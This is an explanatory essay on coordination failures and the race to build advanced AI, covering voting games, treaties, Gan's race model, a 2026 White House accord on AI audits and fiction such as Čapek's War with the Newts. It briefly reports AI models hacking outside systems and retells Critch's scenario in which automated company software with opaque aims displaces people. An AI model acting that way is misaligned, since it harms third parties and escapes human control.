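States find several of Ostrom's conditions hard to meet. Nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere. The groups she studied ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, often neighbours whose families would deal with one another for generations, and the damage from overgrazing shows before a meadow is ruined. The ozone treaty has come close to her conditions where it has worked. Its members monitor the air, and when a country breaks its promises, they first offer help, then issue a caution, and only then suspend its privileges.

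### Binding votes

Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), tested a common rule in a game like the one at the Montpellier science festival. Each "generation" was a group of five. The first had 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. As in Montpellier, if a group took more than half, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another.

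Of 18 games that reached a second generation, only 4 passed on a full pool, and none did so by the fourth generation. Yet 68 percent of the players took their fair share of 10 units or less. In another 20 games, the players voted by each proposing an amount, and everyone received the middle proposal. All 20 pools survived to the end.

Much of the difference comes from how many players have to hold back. If each player has a 68 percent chance of holding back and otherwise takes 20, all five hold back only 15 percent of the time, and a single greedy player can ruin the pool. Under the voting rule only three need to hold back, and at least three do 81 percent of the time. Voting also changed people's choices. With 88 percent now proposing 10 or less, the figure rises to about 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that, without voting, some people had taken more because they feared that others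 would.

The vote had to bind everyone to preserve the pool. In a third version of the game, three players followed the vote and two took what they liked, an arrangement that resembles a treaty some countries ignore. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 percent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 percent when it bound only three players.

Nobody in the game gained by leaving anything for later groups, so selfish players would have voted to empty the pool. The vote protected the future only because most players already cared about it a little, and the stakes were small. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) found that voting still worked when players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. In the climate games where an unknown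 threshold ruined cooperation, players could make only non-binding pledges. Balmford and colleagues also warn that elected representatives can do worse than direct votes, which matters because governments negotiate treaties.

If members of the Montreal Protocol can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the cuts on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds those who opposed it. Members have always reached consensus, though perhaps partly because they knew they could be outvoted.

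### Institutions for future generations

Other reforms try to directly make governments think further ahead. Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and created a commissioner to monitor those bodies. The commissioner can review a decision and make recommendations, which the public body has to answer, but cannot overrule the decision.

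Supporters of the Welsh law often cite a planned motorway around Newport, which the commissioner had criticised and the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled in 2019. He gave its cost as a reason, but said he would have refused it on environmental grounds even if Wales could have afforded it. The law may have helped him refuse it, but one cancelled road can't show how often the law changes decisions. A better test would compare similar decisions by Welsh and English councils before and after 2015.

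Stronger bodies have not lasted, and a short-sighted parliament can abolish the office meant to make it protect the future. In 2001 the Israeli parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to comment on bills, but it let the post lapse after a single term. Hungary merged its ombudsman for future generations into a general ombudsman's office within a few years.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill go further, proposing government research institutes, assessments of how laws would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and eventually a legislative chamber to represent later generations. No country has tried such a chamber. The best evidence for the general idea comes from small experiments. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo and colleagues had groups in Japan choose how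 to divide money with the groups that followed them. When one member was assigned to speak for the later groups, 60 percent of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of groups without such a member. Unlike most legislators, the members who spoke for later groups did not have to win elections.

Even an effective office of this kind could not solve a jurisdiction problem, such as who should pay for a worldwide search for new viruses.

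### Liability and sharing the prize

Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, so the actor has to take damage to others into account. In the ten-state game, arming leaves a state £1 billion better off on average and carries a 1 percent chance of causing a flood. Being certain to owe more than £100 billion after a flood would be enough to deter it, even though the damage to the other nine states would be £900 billion. But a state that had just suffered £100 billion of damage might be unable to pay. If it could pay only £50 billion, it would still gain on average by arming. For harms on this scale, payment has to come in advance, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

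American nuclear reactor owners share part of the cost of one another's accidents. Each owner carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the owners contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. The public bears any losses above that. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though fear of stricter regulation was probably a stronger motive than the shared cost.

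Sharing the prize works by reducing the reward for coming first. In the race Tan describes, the technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the prize is 30 and the deployment cost is 10, so the advantage of going first is 14 (0.8 × 30 − 10). If the winner must give its rival 30 percent of the prize, that advantage falls to −0.4 (0.8 × (21 − 9) − 10), and neither has a reason to hurry.

Four countries made a similar agreement to protect fur seals in 1911. Hunters from Canada and Japan were shooting seals in the open sea, killing females and losing many of the bodies. Russia and the United States owned most of the islands where the seals bred. The treaty stopped hunting at sea, and in return Russia and the United States each gave Canada and Japan 15 percent apiece of the skins they took on land. The members also banned imports of skins from seals killed at sea. The Alaskan herd grew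 to well over a million by the 1940s. The harvest came every year, so a country that broke its promise could expect the others to resume hunting. Some people have proposed that AI developers promise to share a single enormous prize, but the other companies would have no similar way to make the winner keep its promise.

### What the embargo at Vaduz lacked

Britain asked the other countries to stop arming the newts but proposed no penalty for selling and no payment for stopping. In the earlier table of the cautious state and the seller, the seller gains 1 by breaking the embargo. A fine of 2 for breaking it, or a payment of 2 for keeping it, would make the seller better off keeping it, and the cautious state would then keep it too.

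In the novel, only the newts use such tools. When Britain bans supplies to them, the Chief Salamander responds with a blockade and, in the same broadcast, increases his orders for German explosives tenfold (Project Gutenberg Australia text). The states could have threatened to stop trading with any country that sold to him. His orders made up about a fifth of heavy industry's output, so a seller cut off from its other customers would probably have lost more than he could pay.

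Inspection was also easier than the delegates claimed, because the explosives were made in factories on land, even though nobody could count cannon on the seabed. The Montreal Protocol similarly relies on counts of the ozone-depleting chemicals each country produces, imports and exports, rather than inspections of every refrigerator.

Compensation would have been harder in the newts' case, because one factory in five depended on them and no delegate had a substitute, whereas DuPont's customers could buy another coolant.

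## How well does this describe the race to build advanced AI?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies and the maker of the Claude models, thinks that competition makes his industry more dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and calls on developers to slow down. Researchers had modelled this problem years before Anthropic was founded.

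### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out a simple model of a race that later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

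A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its care by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *e* times its level of care. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when care equals

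*µ* / (*en*),

or 1 if that number is above 1. Care therefore falls as the teams become more numerous or more hostile. It rises with *µ*, because when ability matters a lot, cutting corners gains a team little.

Armstrong and his co-authors derive similar formulas for teams that know more. With *µ* at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
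|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader who sees a rival close behind will take risks to stay ahead. But the teams can't make agreements, and knowledge may help teams that can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a newer model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

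The size of the disaster matters in this race, although it cancelled out in Tan's. Enmity is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 30, losing 0 and a disaster −100, enmity is 30/130, or 0.23. If a disaster is worth −1,000, enmity falls to 0.03, and each team takes more care because its own care changes the risk.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

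In a model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, developers choose how fast to go instead of how careful to be. The model covers a "takeoff", which starts when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three developers each put a fixed 5 percent of their compute, meaning their chips, data centres and electricity, into safety research and divide the rest between serving customers and research on making AI more capable.

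More capable AI is more dangerous, and so is a rapid jump to a new level of capability. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers and builds up month by month, so a slower developer knows more by the time it reaches each level. But it also spends longer exposed to the danger at each level. With Gan's figures, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the longer exposure raises it, so slowing down is safer overall.

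| | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three developers race** | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| **They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize** | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| **A common rule sets one pace for all three** | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| **A common rule that may add at most a year** | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
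| **Two developers race** | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| **Four or five developers race** | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |

In the model, a developer can finish on 0.06 percent of its compute because its stock doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of the stock is more than all the compute the developer had at the start.

The common rule sets the pace that would be best for the three developers together. It leaves out the lives that would be lost in a catastrophe and what customers would gain from having better AI sooner.

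### What pushes the developers

Gan explains the pull to race using the value of a month, which is roughly the proportion by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises if all three developers take a month longer. Under the common rule, they keep slowing down until another month would raise that chance by only about 0.25 percent. When they race, they go so fast that another month would still raise it by about 8.3 percent, but none of them takes the extra month.

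Gan assumes that developers discount at 3 percent a year, so a month's delay reduces the value of what each hopes to gain by 0.25 percent. If one of the three developers waits alone, it bears that whole loss, but the danger falls by only a third as much as if all three waited. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would be worth at least 0.75 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of that threshold. The other 0.50 comes from an externality, because the developer ignores the safety its delay would give its two rivals.

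Waiting also makes a developer less likely to finish first. A year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so waiting a month reduces its prospects by another 2.5 percent. For the same reason as before, the month must be worth three times that, or 7.5 percent. The race to be first therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the 8.3 percent.

The contest's share of the added risk is harder to state because the two forces multiply each other, so the share depends on which one Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the 6 percent under the common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65 percent.

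Gan inferred the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability, worked out how strong a pull that would take, and attributed to the contest whatever discounting and the externality didn't explain. The split therefore depends on how patient the developers are. If they discounted at 20 percent a year, which is not an unusual return for investors in young companies to demand, discounting and the externality would supply 5.0 of the 8.3 and the contest only 3.3. Short-termism would then explain much of the pull, both directly and because the externality multiplies it.

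### Where the numbers come from

Gan took four judgements from a scenario: the 75 percent, the 18 months, the three developers and the effect of safety rules on the risk. They come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by a group that forecasts AI progress. It offers the figures "for the sake of example" and describes its authors as highly uncertain about the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

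Gan therefore repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A month is then worth only 1.7 percent to racing developers, and the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest explains 69 percent of the gap if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

If the chance that racing causes a catastrophe is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality are enough, without the contest, to make developers race at least as fast as Gan assumes. In the surveys he cites, AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan thinks the right figure is higher, since his model assumes a full-speed takeoff and the survey questions did not. Still, the contest is the main cause of racing only if racing is very dangerous. A common rule is better than racing in every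 case he reports, though its advantage shrinks as the danger falls.

### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia sells chips to the other five companies, which compete to build AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

 

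Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories promised. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and independent directors will oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

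In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before by speeding up. If audits got every developer to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, racing developers would put all the rest into capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule, the same spending on safety would bring it down to 4.1 percent. Audits might do more than this suggests, because they could catch a dangerous system before it did harm, which Gan's model leaves out.

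If one of the three developers slowed down alone, cutting its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

Some developers now ask for limits on themselves, much as DuPont did in 1986. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. One of them is a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for settling such choices through democratic processes. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace AI research done by AI, according to the Washington think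 tank IFP.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei's appeal because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he made it. A leader has something to gain from a rule that slows everyone, but DuPont also stood to gain from the limits on CFCs, and those limits worked. Karpf's objection is strongest against letting the industry write or enforce the rule. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law, a problem Gan raises for any common rule.

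Developers have also left themselves room to respond to careless rivals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. The October 2024 version said the company might lower them if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, the company would acknowledge the danger and press the government to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 likewise allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it first confirmed that the risk had changed and announced the adjustment.

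These clauses make sense in an assurance game. They also resemble the reasoning of the newts' suppliers, each of whom could say that one more shipment made little difference. But in Gan's model, restraint by one developer out of three lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. The argument that one's own contribution is small gets stronger as the number of developers grows.

### Protection from impatient shareholders

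Anthropic has tried to protect itself from the pressures that Stein described. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. In 2023 it also described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares. These shares let them choose directors, eventually a majority of the board. Stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but only by a very large majority.

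A board chosen this way has less reason to fear a bad quarter. In Gan's baseline this would help little, because impatience hardly drives the race. If all three developers stopped discounting the future, the value of a month at which they refuse to wait would fall only from 8.3 to 7.5 percent, because they would still be competing to be first. If they had been discounting at 20 percent a year, the same change would lower it much more, from 8.3 to 3.3 percent.

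The directors appointed by the trustees could decide that Anthropic should stop competing for first place. Its rivals would then slow down only partly, and the company would find it harder to raise money for compute. So the trust makes restraint possible but does not remove the incentives against it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to share the worry about shareholders. Basu reports that Altman put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want it to win the race. Better-informed shareholders would not necessarily help either. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

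### Does safety pay?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that care always slows a team down. Many people in the industry disagree. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. A bank or hospital has good reason to choose a model that doesn't leak its data, so a developer can profit by making one.

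However, the market rewards only the safety that customers can see and care about. Customers can't tell whether a developer spent six months or twelve on a dangerous stage of research, and they gain almost nothing personally from the extra six. Amodei now thinks that investing in safety isn't enough without slowing down. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

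Some harm does fall on the developer that causes it. In June 2026 the American government in effect took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before allowing them back (Fortune, 2026). A developer that expects this treatment has a reason to be careful, since it could lose the lead if its model is insecure. The threat works best against faults that officials can find before release. It does less to reduce the danger in Gan's model. Much of that danger arises while developers are still training a stronger system, and three quarters of it falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff.

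### The price of waiting

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slowing AI down could mean more deaths like that, but the developers in Gan's analysis count only their own losses from delay. Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how impatient someone would have to be to prefer the race.

Racing offers a 25 percent chance of reaching the end of the takeoff safely after 18 months, and the common rule offers a 94 percent chance after 69 months. Someone who cared only about getting there safely, and the sooner the better, would prefer racing only at a discount rate above about 37 percent a year. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the choice is between a 75 percent chance after 18 months and a 96 percent chance after about 48, and the same person would prefer racing at any rate above about 10 percent. Someone with a serious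 illness could reasonably discount at those rates, but most other people would not, especially since the estimate leaves out everything a catastrophe would destroy.

The common rule doesn't have to delay development as long as the developers' joint interest implies. Most of the safety gain takes years, but even one extra year lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

### Rivals who are less careful

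A rule on American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones. *Radical Optionality* argues more generally that strict regulation risks pushing AI development to places with less oversight. In Gan's model, all the developers are American and equally careful, so it can't show what happens if the most careful developers slow down and others overtake them.

AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind and rely on American work, but the effect would weaken as they caught up.

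Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether the United States and China are in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, but the paper argues that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The three fear that an American sprint could provoke China into sprinting too, and that the United States might then lose, the rivalry might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of what they built.

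If they are right, the two countries are in something like an assurance game, and false beliefs could cause the race. Better information would help, but Rendall and his co-authors note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

Talks between the US and China have so far aimed at easier targets. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Both countries gain from such a protocol whether or not they are racing, and it requires neither to slow down. IFP wants them to use their AI dialogue to draw up guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

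Verification would probably have to start with compute, since data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. AI Futures Project suggests requiring American developers to spend perhaps 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, and giving auditors the same access as employees. Publication is meant to make cheating pointless, because a company that used the safety share for capability research would give its competitors the results. Gan finds that if every developer immediately published all its capability findings, nobody could get ahead and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But publication would also give the findings to foreign developers, so a government that feared China would be reluctant to require it.

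## What do novels show that models leave out, and the reverse?

Gan's model of the AI race takes its main figures from a scenario told as a story. The ten-state arming game turns a novel into numbers and leaves out much of the novel.

### What the ten-state game leaves out

Every government in the game knows that arming its newts adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a flood, but nobody in Čapek's novel hears the danger stated as a probability. At the London Zoo, a newt called Andy, who has learned to read from the newspaper, asks in the words of a headline whether there will be war, then moves on to the Derby and the best make of braces. The newspaper's readers get their warnings mixed in with racing and advertisements in the same way. A modeller can let players underestimate a risk, but the novel shows people who have the information and give it about as much attention as the racing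 tips.

The novel also shows how people come to depend on the newts without anyone deciding to, as each farmer switches to a crop that sells. Once a novelist has drawn attention to this process, a modeller can calculate how long it takes. Suppose there are ten states, and each suffers a harm of 10 if they all arm. If the gain from arming starts at 2 and grows by 20 percent a year, it passes 10 in the ninth year. Until then, every government would be better off under a treaty that everyone kept, and afterwards none would. If the gain grew by 10 percent a year, they would have about 17 years. Čapek shows that people miss such a deadline because nothing in particular happens on the day it passes.

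Blame is easy to divide in the game, where each state adds one of the ten percentage points. In the novel, blame spreads until nobody seems to hold any. A small change to the game reproduces this. Suppose the flood is certain once five states have armed, and all ten arm. Each state can truthfully say that the flood would have come without it, even though together they caused it. This excuse is weaker if nobody knows how many armed states it takes. If every number from one to ten is equally likely, one state's refusal has a one in ten chance of preventing the flood.

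Čapek would probably have liked that result. A critic who writes as pico (2023) in *The Solute Book Club* takes the doorman Povondra to represent Czechoslovakia, a small country whose fate the great powers were negotiating. On this reading, Čapek was asking his compatriots not to use their insignificance as an excuse.

The game's largest omission is the newts. All ten players are states, and the newts appear only as the £2 billion that each state gains by arming them. The delegates at Vaduz would have drawn up the same list of players until the newts' lawyers arrived. Anyone who writes down a game has to choose the players, and people easily forget that those who do the work may have plans. As pico points out, the newts in the novel replace exploited workers rather than symbolise them. An employer who swaps troublesome workers for newts thinks he has removed a player from his game, but he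 has added one he doesn't recognise. Recalculating the game would never have revealed the omission, because the payoffs don't show that a player is missing.

### What the game adds

In the last chapter, Čapek's author argues with an inner voice that wants him to save humanity. He replies that he did what he could and warned people in time, that the pamphleteer X was partly himself, and that everyone had sound economic and political reasons why nobody could stop the trade.

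The author is right that warnings were unlikely to work, since the governments in the game already know the odds and arm anyway. But something else might have worked. The sound reasons that defeated the author were mostly payoffs, and a treaty with penalties for selling explosives could have changed them.

He has a case about the end of the trade, when the gain from continuing may have grown too large for any government to want a treaty. But judged by the game, his despair comes too early for most of the novel. Čapek may have wanted readers to object to it too, since he would probably not have published such a long warning in 1936 if he thought warnings were useless.

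### Four other disasters

In Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* (1963), a physicist invents ice-nine, a form of water that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. His three children divide it after his death. One trades her share for a husband, another uses his to buy a high post under a Caribbean dictator, and a Soviet dancer gets the third child's share during a brief affair with him. The dictator, dying of cancer, kills himself with ice-nine, and an accident tips his body into the sea. By the logic of the ten-state game, nobody should have parted with a chip, since even a small chance of ending the world outweighs a job or a husband. The children don't think about it. The catastrophe requires only carelessness and enough owners. If five owners each run a 1 percent chance of an accident every year, the sea has a 63 percent chance of freezing within twenty years, though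 none of them wants that.

John Brunner's *The Sheep Look Up* (1972) follows a year in which pollution ruins the United States. Most of the harm is an externality, and people respond by buying private protection, such as household water filters, which then clog with bacteria. Families who think they can buy clean water have less reason to press for clean rivers, so the filters weaken the demand for a common rule. The ten-state game leaves out this effect. One of Brunner's characters, Thomas Grey, works on a computer simulation of the world to find a way out, and announces on television that nature could recover if humanity got rid of its 200 million most wasteful members. He has found a condition that would change the outcome, but his simulation doesn't include whether anybody would agree to it.

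In Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers discover a comet that will hit the Earth in about six months. The president delays a response because of the midterm elections. Later she calls off a mission to deflect the comet because a technology billionaire who funds her wants to mine it. His company would get most of the profit, while everyone would bear the risk. Her decision involves an externality but not a prisoner's dilemma, since no rival forces her to make it. Ordinary discounting can't explain her choices, because someone who discounted at 33 percent a year would still count a loss six months away at 87 percent of its size.

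The film is best at showing how people talk about danger. In a scene that the magazine C3 Newsmag singles out, the president and her chief of staff treat a 99.78 percent chance of impact as uncertain and decide to call it 70 percent. A modeller would see no reason for the change, since a 70 percent chance of extinction calls for the same action, but 70 percent sounds more like a matter of opinion. The climate scientist Michael Mann told The World (2022) that polluters and their political allies similarly don't want people to look at what is plainly evident.

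In Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake* (2003), by contrast, one man intends the disaster. Crake, a genetic engineer at a biotechnology company, hides a lethal virus in a pill that the company sells around the world as a sexual stimulant and a protection against disease. The companies have terrible incentives, and Crake believes that one of them spreads new illnesses through its vitamins to sell the cures. The industry also gave him his laboratory and his customers. But stopping Crake alone would have prevented the plague, while stopping any one of Čapek's suppliers would have changed almost nothing. Even if a common rule had made every company behave decently, Crake would still have wanted to kill nearly everyone.

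### Is a story evidence?

All these disasters happen because an author decided that they would. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, objects to people who bring up *The Terminator* in discussions of AI. He argues that they use the film as if it were a historical case, even though they don't believe it. A storyteller has to follow a single line through the future and can't attach probabilities to it. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. Ten plot turns that are each 80 percent likely, given the ones before, have only an 11 percent chance of all happening. Stories also have to entertain, and Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, though this may be far likelier than a heroic victory over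 robots.

According to Yudkowsky, the one thing an author can't say is "I don't know". Čapek comes closer to saying it than most. As pico notes, his novel opens with a Czech word that means "if you were to". Its last word is *nevím*, "I don't know".

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to make a point about brain implants, he replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character didn't exist. Critics who argue about what would have happened if Povondra had turned the captain away in Čapek's *War with the Newts* make the same mistake, because no fact could settle the question. A reader can still take a mechanism from the novel, such as dependence that grows through sensible purchases, and look for it in the real world. Refrigerator makers came to depend on CFCs in much the same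 way.

Yudkowsky also worries about framing, and Čapek's novel is more open to this criticism. A debate that begins with *The Matrix* soon turns to who will win, and one that begins with Čapek's armed newts may likewise focus on the enemy, even though climate change and bank failures have no enemy leader like his Chief Salamander.

A modeller who sets the gain from arming at 2 is also choosing a tragedy, since a much smaller or larger gain would remove the trap. But readers can change the number and see what happens, as Gan did with the chance of catastrophe in his race model. Readers of *War with the Newts* have no such way to test what an honest delegation at Vaduz would have changed. A model's choice of players and moves is harder to challenge than its numbers, because it looks like plain description. For example, the 1903 memorandum by British officers on a Persian railway covers every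 case except the one in which neither side builds.

### Stories that work like models

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) combines fiction and analysis. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, borrows Moloch, a god who demands sacrifices, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Moloch is his answer to who keeps a system going when everybody hates it. (Čapek seems to have had the god in mind too. According to pico, he saw how closely *mlok* and *Molch*, the Czech and German words for salamander, resemble the name.) Alexander doesn't believe anyone is in charge, and he imagines the system as a person to show how little it resembles one.

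He lists fourteen traps, and for most of them he shows that the solution is obvious to someone looking at the whole system but out of reach for everyone inside it. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each pays $300 to avoid a loss of $1,000, but any farmer can switch off the filter, save $300 and lose only $1. These figures meet the condition for the trap in the ten-state game, because $300 lies between the harm one farm's waste does to a single farm ($1) and the harm it does to all of them ($1,000).

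Alexander also imagines a country where everyone must take electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. Nobody profits from this, and if people were sure that all the others would stop at noon, they would stop too. The fish farmers would keep polluting even if they were sure the others would stop, because each would still save money by it, so they need an inspector or a fine. A reader who remembers only the name Moloch may miss that difference.

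Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination have so far kept such traps from ruining everything. He expects technology to weaken the first three. For example, a coffee plantation has to offer tolerable wages while it needs workers, but not once a robot can pick the beans. He is drawn to the idea of a single ruler with no competitors, though he admits that this risks a Stalin. Such a ruler probably could not exist, because even a dictator has to keep his generals and officials loyal.

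A reply on the blog Nintil calls the essay too pessimistic and argues that niceness can win if people are, say, 95 percent selfish instead of 100. That wouldn't be enough to keep Alexander's lake clean. A farmer who cares 5 percent as much about each other farm's income as about his own would count the harm from his waste as about $51 a month, far below the $300 cost of the filter. He would have to care roughly 30 percent as much for the filter to be worthwhile. If the filter cost $40, 5 percent would be enough, so a little goodwill can prevent milder traps.

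The AI researcher Andrew Critch comes closer to a model in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his first "production web" story, companies adopt software that automates their managers, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they can run without people. They make so many cheap goods that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

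Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, crossing out and adding words so that readers can see the changes. In a third version, the banks automate to keep up instead of falling behind. Every version ends the same way, so Critch attributes the disaster to competitive pressure, which produces the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Someone who wanders off will rejoin the others, and persuading the whole group not to go can be easier than persuading one person.

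Modellers test a conclusion by changing one thing and checking the result. Critch varies his story in the same way, but he also decides how each version ends, so the three matching endings show that he finds all of them believable. Someone who lowered the price of the fish farmers' filter step by step would find the price at which they started buying it. Critch's stories include no such point. In his third version, countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind. He could have tried a version in which those countries refused to trade with the lax ones, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did, and asked how many countries it would take to change the ending.

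The stories also rely on the companies' software having aims that nobody fully understands. If it did what shareholders wanted, the companies might still race, because each would bear only a small part of the harm. But shareholders need drinking water, so they would have reason to support a common rule, while software with other aims would not. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competition between companies, and thinks both are arguably necessary.

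### Do stories change minds?

In 2020, the literary scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues published the first experiment on whether climate fiction changes readers' opinions, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*. They recruited Americans who were concerned or cautious about global warming. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) gives the number of participants as 1,671. Some read a Paolo Bacigalupi story set in a future drought, others read a Helen Simpson story about people today avoiding the subject of climate change, and a control group read a story by David Foster Wallace. Both climate stories left readers more worried and more likely to expect that warming would harm them personally. The effects were small to medium and were no longer statistically significant a month later.

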